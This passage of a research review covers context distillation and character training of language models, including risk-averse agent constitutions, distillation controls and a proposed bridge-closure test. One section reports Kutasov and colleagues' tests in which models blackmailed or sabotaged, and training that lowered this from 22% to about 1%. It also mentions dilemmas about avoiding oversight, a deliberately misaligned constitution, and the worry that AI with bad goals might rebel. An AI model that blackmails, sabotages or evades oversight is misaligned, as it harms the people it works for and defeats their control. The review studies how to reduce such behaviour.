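Another test comes closer to measuring whether models learn consequences that their training left unstated. Maiya and colleagues offered each model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge model inferred the choice, and 25,000 such choices gave each trait an Elo score, like a chess player's rating. The constitutions described only desired traits, yet opposing traits became less popular. For example, models trained to be loving chose arrogance less often. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learn the spirit of the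 constitution as well as the letter. Elo scores are relative, so some traits have to fall when others rise. The fall in opposing traits is still informative, but a model that has read a lot of English already connects love with a lack of arrogance.

### From chat to tools

All these tests used chat, as the training had. A later replication with ten of the released characters first reproduced the chat results, with scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. It then tested the same models as agents. Each model received a long system prompt, a set of tools and a task, and made tool calls until it sent an email. On the text of these emails, the classifier's scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, which suggests that much of the character had not carried over. Some of it had, since the original models scored close to chance, which is 0.09 for eleven characters. Students from the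 distillation stage alone scored 0.18 to 0.26.

The replication is, by its own description, a small case study with modest evidence, and the drop varied a lot between characters. One reader objected that the models might hold back their character in any email, with or without tools. The classifier was also trained on chat answers, so it could miss sarcasm in an email. Without an in-context score, the replication can't rule out that a model with the sarcastic constitution in its prompt would write equally plain emails.

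Characters also differ in how far they spread within chat. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes models trained to show a persona when answering questions on one topic, then tested on other topics. Sycophancy appeared on the new topics about as often as on the trained one. An unsafe persona spread more when training changed the model's earlier layers than when it changed the later ones.

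*OSPD* (2026) tests a student model on fictional characters absent from its training. The teacher gets a character's full profile, and the student gets a condensed version. The student's score fell by 0.08 on new characters from familiar genres and by 0.20 on new characters from unfamiliar genres. Its ability to fill out a short profile therefore carried over to new characters, but less well to those from unfamiliar genres.

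Kutasov and colleagues found much better transfer from chat to tools in their tests of blackmail and sabotage. Besides training on situations similar to the tests, they trained on conversations in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The assistant had no tools and no goal of its own to protect.

Claude first wrote the training answers with a system prompt that encouraged it to follow Anthropic's constitution. It then reviewed each conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in its context, and rewrote the answer to fit. Training on the rewritten answers reduced misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. Training on the first answers reduced it only to 19%, so general encouragement achieved little. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constitution, because rewriting also gave Claude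 a second attempt at the answer. Having Claude rewrite its answers without the constitution would show how much the second attempt contributed.

These answers amounted to only 3 million tokens of training text, while training on situations resembling the tests took about 85 million to get a similar result. The student also did better on a broader automated assessment. The constitution doesn't directly mention the test scenarios, so the student had applied what it learned from advising others to its own conduct. But, as with the 2021 assistant, the character was already familiar, since Claude Sonnet 4 could presumably recognize blackmail as wrong before this training.

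### A character with a number in it

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) distilled a character whose decisions can be calculated. The character is based on a proposal by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, who argue that an AI with bad goals would be less dangerous if it disliked risk. Humans could then pay it a modest sum to cooperate, because it would prefer a certain payment to a risky rebellion.

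The constitution describes an agent that is "risk-averse, not timid" and gives its utility function, which converts a gain or loss of x dollars into a measure of how good it is for the agent:

u(x) = −e^(−αx), with α = 0.01 per dollar.

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. The agent prefers whichever option has the highest average utility. To put a price on a gamble X, one finds its certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the agent considers equally good:

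CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)].

A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing pays $50 on average but is worth only about $38 to this agent. The average of e^(−0.01X) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1, or 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 is about 38. The agent should therefore accept a sure $39 instead of the flip, but turn down a sure $37.

The agent gains very little from large prizes. If the coin flip paid $1 million, e^(−0.01X) would be practically zero for a win, and the flip would be worth −100 × ln 0.5, or about $69, to the agent. No prize could make the flip worth more, so such an agent would be cheap to pay. But the agent should still take good bets. A 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138 to it, so it should prefer that to a sure $5.

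Dhoot and colleagues trained four models with student-written text and reverse KL. The teacher was the same model with the constitution in its prompt. The distillation inputs were 960 short situations on subjects from farming to legal settlements. One asks whether to take a 20% raise at a new job with less security. They excluded menus of options with numerical probabilities, because those were the test. (About nineteen situations mention a probability in passing.)

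The constitution had twelve versions, which differed in three respects. Some included worked examples of gambles, some included a table of utilities, and half described the agent while the other half gave it procedures to follow.

### Choosing from a menu

In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing the $70,000. The second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of the same loss. The agent described in the constitution should choose the first.

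The table shows the percentage of questions where each model made the choice the constitution implies, averaged over three sets of 200 questions. The three baselines were trained directly on menus of this kind with smaller stakes. Two learned from 1,000 worked answers and one from 600 pairs of better and worse answers. The table includes only whichever baseline did best.

| Model | Untrained | Constitution in the prompt | Best of 12 students | Average of 12 students | Best baseline |
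|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 | 84.6 | 53.7 | 48.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7 | 85.8 | 39.3 | 32.2 | 43.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 77.2 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 68.6 | 88.6 |

The best Gemma students recovered practically all of the benefit of having the constitution in the prompt, while the best Qwen students recovered only 23% and 31%. Picking the best of twelve students favors them over the baselines, which had one run each. But the average Gemma-4-12B student also beat every baseline, even though these students had not trained on any menus.

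Results from control students show that the description caused the change. When Dhoot and colleagues distilled a character who looks after a small town's mineral collection, the Gemma models chose the cautious option only 22% and 19% of the time. With a risk-seeking character, the models chose it 4% and 3% of the time. The students must have learned something about risk that they could use in a new format, rather than just repeating answers from training.

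It is less clear how precisely the students learned the intended risk aversion. In the $70,000 question, an agent with a hundredth of it would make the same choice. A student with any strong dislike of losses could probably answer many questions with such large stakes correctly without having learned the right α.

More training greatly improved the best Gemma-4-12B student, which chose correctly 20% of the time after 4 million tokens of its own text and 83% after 8 million. The Qwen3.5-9B students peaked after 1 to 2 million tokens and then declined slightly, so more training of the same kind would probably not have helped them.

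The training loss predicted these results poorly. At the end of training, the average divergence from the teacher was about 0.012 nats per token for the best Qwen3.8-27B student and 0.021 for the best Gemma-4-31B student. The Qwen student matched its teacher more closely than the Gemma student did on the open-ended situations, but it did far worse on the menus. The two models may have started at different distances from their teachers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the loss was measured only on the training inputs, so it could be low even when a student did badly on the menus.

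A student's answers about its own character were an equally poor guide to its choices. The best Qwen3.8-27B student gave the risk-averse answer to 97% of questions about whether it would, for example, say that it prefers safe investments, but made the risk-averse choice on only 39% of the menus. The best Gemma-4-31B baseline showed the opposite pattern, scoring 89% on the menus and 53% on the questions, compared with 51% on the questions for the untrained model.

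### Five other formats

The baselines might have learned the look of the menus instead of an attitude to risk. To check, Dhoot and colleagues wrote five new sets of 64 to 70 questions:

- The choice is buried in a larger piece of work.
- The model commits to a choice by calling a tool.
- The probabilities are words such as "likely".
- The model divides a budget between a gamble and safety, with no options to pick from.
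- The model should accept a favourable gamble, which tests for too much caution.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first four columns of figures are averages over the first four formats, and the last column covers the favourable gambles. The students shown are those that did best on the menus.

| Model | Untrained | Constitution in the prompt | Student | Three baselines | Student, favourable gambles |
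|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.3 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 52.4–56.5 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.1 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 45.7–49.6 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 47.2 | 73.3 | 77.2 | 46.4–85.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.6 | 84.5 | 75.0 | 50.6–82.9 | 0.0 |

The order of the models is almost the reverse of their order on the menus. The Qwen students, which did poorly on the menus, beat every baseline by a wide margin and also beat their own teachers. The Gemma students did worse than the best baselines.

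A difference in the prompts may explain much of this. On the menus, a system prompt instructed every model to think briefly, not to explain its calculations and to return only an option's label. On the new formats, the students had no system prompt. Under the constitution, the agent should write out the expected utilities before it chooses, so the menu prompt discouraged a step that the training had encouraged. The prompted teachers handled the menus anyway, perhaps because the constitution was still in their context. Without the system prompt, the Qwen students wrote at length on the budget questions, with a median of 3,924 tokens for the 9B model and 2,451 for the 27B. But the questions also changed, so testing this explanation would require running the original menus without the system prompt.

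The budget questions are the best evidence that a student can learn how risk-averse the described agent is, and not only that it is risk-averse. The right share of the budget to gamble varied from 8% to 69%, with a median of 13%. Dhoot and colleagues compared each answer with the shares that would suit the described agent, a much more cautious agent and an agent indifferent to risk. The Qwen students' answers were closest to the described agent's share on 75% (9B) and 86% (27B) of questions, up from 9% and 11% before training. Their median share was 16%. By contrast, two of the three baselines for Qwen3.8-27B usually gave a very short answer that put the whole budget into the gamble.

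The Gemma-4-31B student put nothing into the gamble on any budget question, usually answering in two tokens. It also refused every favourable gamble, although its teacher had accepted all of them. It averaged 75.0%, with perfect scores on three formats and zero on the budget questions, as it would if it always took the safest option. Despite having the highest score on the menus, the student had apparently learned to avoid risk but not how much risk to avoid. There was already a sign of this on a separate set of menus that penalizes too much caution, where its score fell from 82.0% before training to 61.5%.

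The Gemma-4-12B student was also too cautious, but so was its teacher, which accepted only 57.8% of the favourable gambles. For this model, distillation probably passed on the teacher's mistake.

The constitutions make the task easier than working out a choice from a vague description. They state the formula and explain how to use it, and eight of the twelve include worked gambles. A student that has learned the formula can apply it in any format. The Qwen students' success is therefore good evidence that a stated rule can transfer to new cases, but weaker evidence that a student can discover consequences nobody spelled out.

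### Describing an agent or giving it instructions

The declarative constitutions describe what the agent is like, for example "I am content with enough." The procedural ones describe what it does in a given situation, in sentences that open with phrases such as "When a risk is small and tolerable". Students trained on the declarative versions did better on the menus for all four models. The difference was largest for Gemma-4-31B, whose students averaged 80% with declarative wording and 57% with procedural. The wording made almost no difference to the prompted Gemma-4-31B teacher, which averaged about 87% with declarative constitutions and 86% with procedural ones.

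Dhoot and colleagues suggest that "I am risk-averse" describes a whole character, while a procedure applies only to a particular situation. Another possible reason is that a general attitude, like the 2021 assistant's manner, affects almost every training answer, while the training left out the cases where a procedure for comparing gambles applies most clearly.

More detail didn't reliably help. Adding worked gambles usually lowered scores, particularly for the Gemma models, and the table of utilities had mixed effects.

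### Changes that the description didn't ask for

Training also made the students more inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. On a test of this preference, the average student's score rose from 55% to 68% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 33% to 72% for Qwen3.8-27B, from 25% to 43% for Gemma-4-12B and from 7% to 26% for Gemma-4-31B. Dhoot and colleagues count this as an unintended side effect. Training on the mineral collector's constitution raised the Qwen models' scores about half as much, so some of the rise came from distillation in general. The rest may be a reasonable consequence of the description, since an agent that gains almost nothing from money beyond a few hundred dollars has little reason to wait for a larger sum.

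Other results also depend on what the constitution implies. Under the constitution, the agent is cautious with its own resources but follows a user's preferences when handling the user's money. After training, the best Gemma-4-31B student made the cautious choice with its own computing budget 81% of the time, up from 23%. With a user's money, the figure rose only from 21% to 26%, but this weak transfer may be correct. The best Gemma-4-12B student went from 23% to 57% with a user's money, which suggests that it applied its own caution too widely.

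*Side Effects of Character Training*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, measured such changes across all eleven characters from *Open Character Training*. The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B students taken from the end of the distillation stage, before the later stage of training. The students answered moral dilemmas, and other models judged which answers best fitted each of the eleven constitutions, so each student was compared with its own constitution and the ten others.

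On average, training on a constitution raised a student's Elo score for that constitution by 156 points. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy but only 15 for goodness, probably because the original model had already had a lot of training in being good. Training on any other character, even the loving one, lowered the goodness score.

The most surprising side effect was that the sarcastic student gained 140 points on the misaligned constitution, more than the 115 gained by the student trained to be misaligned. An assistant can like sarcasm without harming people. When the researchers put the sarcastic constitution in the original model's prompt, the connection between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared, because the judges saw the sarcasm as a performance. The distilled student therefore went beyond what the original model did with the same description.

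That difference doesn't show that distillation itself created the connection, because the student learned from GLM's sarcastic answers, and GLM may play a sarcastic assistant more harshly than Qwen does. Scoring GLM's own answers against the misaligned constitution would show whether the student copied the harshness or added it. The judging is also in doubt because the trained models took part in it, and a model trained to be misaligned may be a poor judge.

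## Tests of whether the context itself was absorbed

Few studies of context distillation include a control like Dhoot and colleagues' mineral collector, an unrelated character distilled in the same way. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a student's higher score comes from the information in the context or from an effect that almost any text in the teacher's prompt would have, such as changing how confidently the model writes.

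### Teachers whose context doesn't contain the answer

In mathematics, the teacher's context is often a correct solution to the problem the student is working on. Hao and colleagues tested whether the solution matters. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own attempts and measured its average score on three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), where the original model scores about 20%. Scores rose substantially even when the teacher's prompt contained wrong solutions or solutions to other problems.

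They then replaced the solutions with a general instruction. "Brief" tells the model to cut unnecessary reasoning and answer quickly, "Decisive" to commit to one approach without backtracking, and "Critical" to question every step and consider alternatives.

| Teacher's context | Student's gain (percentage points) | Fall in the teacher's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Brief" | 17.5 | Substantial |
| "Decisive" | 16.9 | Substantial |
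| Correct solutions | 10.6 | Little |
| "Critical" | 1.7 | Little or none |

The entropy, or spread, of next-token probabilities pᵢ is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

A teacher that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. Lower entropy could improve a model's scores without teaching it any mathematics. If a solution needs 20 sound steps in a row and the model picks the sound one with probability 0.95 each time, it finishes correctly 36% of the time. If training raises the probability of those same steps to 0.98, it finishes correctly 67% of the time.

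Entropy can't fully explain the gains, since correct solutions raised the score by 10.6 points while barely lowering entropy. Four contexts are also too few to establish a general relationship. But the result shows that a gain of 10 or even 17 points need not come from anything specific in the context.

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, found the same when the teacher was given solutions to other problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B improved from 28.5% to 45.0% when its teacher had the right solution, and to 55.8% when its teacher had the solution to a different problem.

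Their experiments with Qwen3-4B show that the choice of control matters a great deal. The original model scored 23.2% on AIME 2024. Students scored 30.8% with the right solutions in the teacher's prompt, 31.5% with solutions to other mathematics problems, 18.7% with physics solutions, and 5.2% with a worked example of 1 + 1. A researcher who used only the 1 + 1 example as a control would credit the right solutions with a gain of 26 points, while one who used other mathematics problems would credit them with nothing. (Each condition had a single training run, so small differences mean little.)

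Leaving the context out isn't a neutral control either. When the 4B teacher had only the problem, the student's score fell to 1.2%. If the teacher and student had been given identical prompts, there would have been no training signal at the start, so their prompts presumably differed in some other way.

In other experiments, Qwen3's chain of thought, its "thinking mode", was turned on for the teacher and off for the student. The student can learn from this difference even without a solution. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, measured the two effects separately in Qwen3-1.7B. Distillation raised the model's score by 1.8 points without a solution and by 3.1 points with a polished one. The extra 1.3 points were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing six kinds of context. In SmolLM3-3B, complete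 reasoning traces added 2.0 points halfway through training.

A context can even help the teacher greatly without helping the student. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) collected problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in 12 attempts. In fresh attempts, it solved 1.1% of them unaided, 1.7% with a solution to another problem and 64.2% with the problem's own solution. Yet students scored 15.2 points higher when their thinking-mode teacher had only the problem than when it also had the solution. The in-context score therefore shows what a student could gain from the context, but a student's improvement may have come from something other than the context.

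All four studies concern skills that the models partly had already. An instruction to be brief can't teach a student that the ferry is called *Osprey*, and distilling the wrong definition made Padmanabhan and colleagues' student worse. For new facts, the risk of a misleading result lies mostly in tests of their implications. A teacher told to be careful about travel advice might warn passengers about every bus, and its student would then give the right answer about Bus 12 without having learned that the bridge is closed.

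### Putting the context back

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, propose another test, which is to add the context to the prompt again after distillation. They argue that this should change nothing if the student has absorbed the context. They tried it with 14 combinations of model and task. The tasks were medical questions, the detection of harmful content, the puzzle games Sokoban and FrozenLake, and mathematics. The students had trained on their own text with reverse KL.

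In 8 of the 14 combinations, returning the context lowered accuracy and overturned many correct answers. To measure the second effect, they define the harm rate:

Harm = P(wrong with the context | right without it).

For example, Llama 3.2 3B answered 74.8% of the medical questions correctly without its system prompt and 65.3% with it. It answered 63.1% correctly both ways, 11.7% only without the prompt, and 2.2% only with it. The harm rate, which is the share of correct answers that became wrong when the prompt was added, was therefore about 16%. Average accuracy can hide such changes. Qwen3-1.7B scored almost the same in mathematics with the context (61.6%) as without it (61.7%), but its harm rate was 15.9%.

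The standard loss permits this because it compares the teacher's p(y | C, x) with the student's p(y | x). It doesn't include the student's own p(y | C, x), which is its behaviour with the context in its prompt. Training changes that behaviour too, but nothing constrains the change.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a consistency term:

L = L_distillation + β E_x [ D_KL( p_student(y | x) ‖ p_student(y | C, x) ) ],

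where β sets the term's weight, usually 0.5. The term treats the student's predictions without the context as a fixed target, so it pulls the predictions with the context towards them and not the other way round. A small divergence limits the possible damage. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D nats between two distributions over answers allows the probability of a correct answer to differ by at most √(D/2), or 10 percentage points for D = 0.02.

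The term reduced the harm rate in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7.2 points across all 14. The table gives some of the larger effects, in percent. The 1.7B student learned from a 4B teacher.

| Student and task | Training | Score without the context | Score with the context | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | Standard | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
| | With the term | 74.7 | 75.3 | 1.6 |
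| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | Standard | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
| | With the term | 69.5 | 65.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Sokoban | Standard | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 |
| | With the term | 52.6 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake | Standard | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 |
| | With the term | 74.5 | 70.1 | 13.3 |

The games account for much of the average reduction, which is about 4 points without them. The game scores are also noisy, because each student played each of 128 boards only once with the context and once without, and chose its moves partly at random. Even if the context had no effect, a student that wins 63.8% of its games could lose up to 36% of the games it had won when it replays them. Playing every board twice without the context would show how much of the harm is chance. Each result also comes from a single training run.

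Many of these contexts contained little to absorb. The medical system prompt for Qwen3-8B was "You are a helpful assistant." The original model scored 71.2% without it and 71.4% with it. After distillation, adding this prompt back made 3.7% of the student's correct answers wrong, even though the test used no random sampling. A harm rate of a few percent may therefore mean only that any change to a prompt flips some answers.

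### When the returned prompt made the effect stronger

The 2024 paper *Prompt Baking* had reported almost the opposite. Bhargava and colleagues distilled sets of worked examples into Llama 3, then put the same examples back in the prompt. The distilled model with its examples scored 1.4 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, than the 79.6% that Meta had published for the original model with the same examples. Prompting the distilled model again also often improved its score on several instruction-following tasks.

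These results conflict less than they seem to, because the papers made different comparisons. Bhargava and colleagues mainly compared the distilled model with the original, giving both the prompt. Wang and colleagues compared the distilled model with itself, with and without the prompt. Training also differed: the 2024 student models were trained on the teacher's text with forward KL and a LoRA adapter, while the 2026 student models were trained on their own text with reverse KL, updating all the weights. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time to find out which matters.

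Both results may occur because the effects of training and the prompt add up. In the example of the driver's route, the closure notice multiplied the odds of "tunnel" by 36. If distillation does the same and the notice is then put back in the prompt, the odds rise from 1/4 to 324, and the probability from 0.2 to 0.997. That does no harm when the answer is "tunnel". But if the notice leads the teacher to add 12 minutes to a journey, a student that receives it through both training and the prompt might add 24.

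Bhargava and colleagues deliberately used this by repeatedly distilling the prompted version of the latest student back into the student. They report accuracy on instruction-following tasks 15 to 40 percentage points higher than that of the original prompted model. A stronger effect is useful for an instruction to always be sad, which was one of their prompts, but less desirable when the context calls for a moderate amount of something, such as caution.

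Other experiments found harm, as in Park and colleagues' curse of overexposure, or mixed effects. *SKILL0* (2026) trained an agent on simulated household tasks while gradually withdrawing written advice. The agent completed 87.9% of tasks without the advice and 86.3% with it. The advice lowered its success at heating objects from 86.7% to 77.8% but raised its success on simple pick-up tasks from 95.6% to 98.5%.

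### What an unchanged answer can mean

Suppose a student gives the same answer about Bus 12 with and without the closure notice in its prompt. It may have absorbed the closure, or it may have learned to ignore the notice, in which case it tells the passenger both times that the bus is running.

The consistency term rewards both kinds of student equally, because the divergence is zero whenever the two sets of predictions match. The last FrozenLake result in the table suggests that this is a real risk. After standard training, the context still raised the student's win rate from 73.4% to 86.5%. With the consistency term, the student won only 70.1% of games with the context and had gained just 1.1 points without it, so it had mostly become less able to benefit from the context. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the term may be a poor choice when a student has only partly absorbed the context.

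Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, compared scores with and without "skills", the written instructions that AI agents look up for particular tasks. In one collection, 82 skills had perfect scores both ways and 18 had scores of zero both ways. The difference is zero for all 100, so no rule based on the difference can separate a model that no longer needs the instructions from one that fails even with them. Repeating the tests only measures the same zero more precisely. *Beyond Gain* recommends using the score without the skill, and trusting a high score only if the skill helps some other model, because otherwise the task may be easy.

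A context can also become redundant when a student has never trained on it. In *SkillDuet*, Ji, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on household tasks by reinforcement learning and gave it a fixed set of written advice only in separate test runs. The advice raised the success rate by 27.0 points during the first 50 training steps and by 9.6 during the next 50, but lowered it by 2.0 during the last 50. The agent had learned to do without the advice by practising the tasks. A student in context distillation could similarly improve through practice or the generic changes that come with training, without absorbing the context.

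A student can also fail this test and still have learned a context's implications. Suppose it gives correct routes, arrival times and bus warnings without the notice, but gives confused answers when the notice is included. It might interpret the notice as announcing a second closure, or handle it badly because its training included no questions with the notice attached. This is a practical fault, since a passenger could easily paste the notice into a question. But the fault is in how the student interprets its prompt, and its answers without the notice are still good evidence that it can use the information about the closure.

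### A proposed test

These checks could be combined into one experiment on the bridge notice. What follows is a proposal, not a published study.

The river town is invented, so the researchers would first train its ordinary facts into a model, including the bus routes, the roads and the distance to the next crossing. Every teacher and student would start from that model. They would then compare:

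- the starting model without the notice
- the starting model with the notice in its prompt, which gives the in-context score
- a student distilled from the notice
- a control student distilled from a notice of the same length about a bridge in another town
- a control student distilled from an instruction to be careful about travel advice

Two controls are better than one because irrelevant contexts can have very different effects, as the physics solutions and the 1 + 1 example did. All three students would train on the same distillation inputs for the same length of time. The inputs would include direct questions about Alder Bridge but nothing about buses, taxis or deliveries. The researchers would also search the training answers for these subjects, since a teacher may mention a consequence unprompted.

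The test questions would be sorted by how many steps they require beyond recalling the closure:

| Steps | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has Alder Bridge shut? | Yes |
| 1 | Is Bus 12 running normally? | Probably not, because it uses the bridge |
| 2 | How much farther is the drive from the station to the hospital? | About 6 km, because the usual road uses the bridge and the next crossing is 3 km upstream |
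| 3 | How much longer does that drive take at 30 km/h? | About 12 minutes |

(The last two answers assume that roads follow both banks of the river.)

Some evidence suggests that held-out questions are needed. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model that learned an invented translation task with a phrasebook in its prompt. Training never required some of the phrasebook's rules. Without the phrasebook, the model did no better than chance on translations that required those rules. The rules were arbitrary, so the model couldn't have inferred them from the others, but the result shows that training doesn't necessarily store everything in the prompt.

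Each implication would also appear in several formats, such as an open question, a timetable to correct and a tool call that books a route. Each student would answer once immediately and once after written reasoning. If a student succeeds only after reasoning, it can recall the closure but needs to write it down before using it.

Other questions would check that the student doesn't apply the closure where it is irrelevant. Did Bus 12 run in February? Is Bus 7, which stays on one side of the river, on time? If a passenger mentions that the bridge has since reopened, does the student accept this? Earlier results suggest that students may fail such tests. Bhargava and colleagues distilled a headline about a typhoon in Japan, and their model then correctly advised a user there to take an umbrella. But in preliminary tests, some models also brought up recently distilled news unprompted. *Prior-as-Skill*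 (2026) tested students that had stored the usual order of events in their weights. These students did better when the decisive video frames were missing and worse when the frames contradicted the usual order, and those with larger gains had larger losses. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), the teacher adjusted its actions to each situation, but four students distilled from it all learned roughly the same fixed adjustment for every situation.

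For questions with k steps, let S_k be the student's accuracy, N_k the accuracy of the better control student and T_k the in-context score. The share of the notice's benefit that the student recovered is then

R_k = (S_k − N_k) / (T_k − N_k).

Suppose the three scores are 75%, 30% and 90% on one-step questions, which gives R₁ = 0.75, and 36%, 25% and 80% on two-step questions, which gives R₂ = 0.2. The student would then have learned the closure's immediate consequences but few of the more distant ones. Where T_k is close to N_k, the notice hardly helps even the teacher, so those questions can't show what the student learned.

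The results would favour different explanations:

| What the student learned | Held-out implications | Questions where the closure is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| A general habit, such as caution | Better than before training, but no better than the better control | Worse if the habit is caution |
| A list of answers | No better than before training, despite good answers to the trained questions | Unchanged |
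| A blanket rule, such as warning about every journey in town | Better than both controls | Worse |
| The closure as a fact it can use | Better than both controls and close to the in-context score | Unchanged |

The last step would put the notice back in the prompt, and a separate run would add an unrelated notice instead. If both notices lower the scores, the student probably handles unfamiliar prompts badly. If only the original notice lowers them, the effects of the prompt and the training may be adding up. Neither result would change the conclusion from the held-out questions. The experiment would also need many invented towns with different notices, because the consequences of a single notice might be unusually easy or hard to infer.
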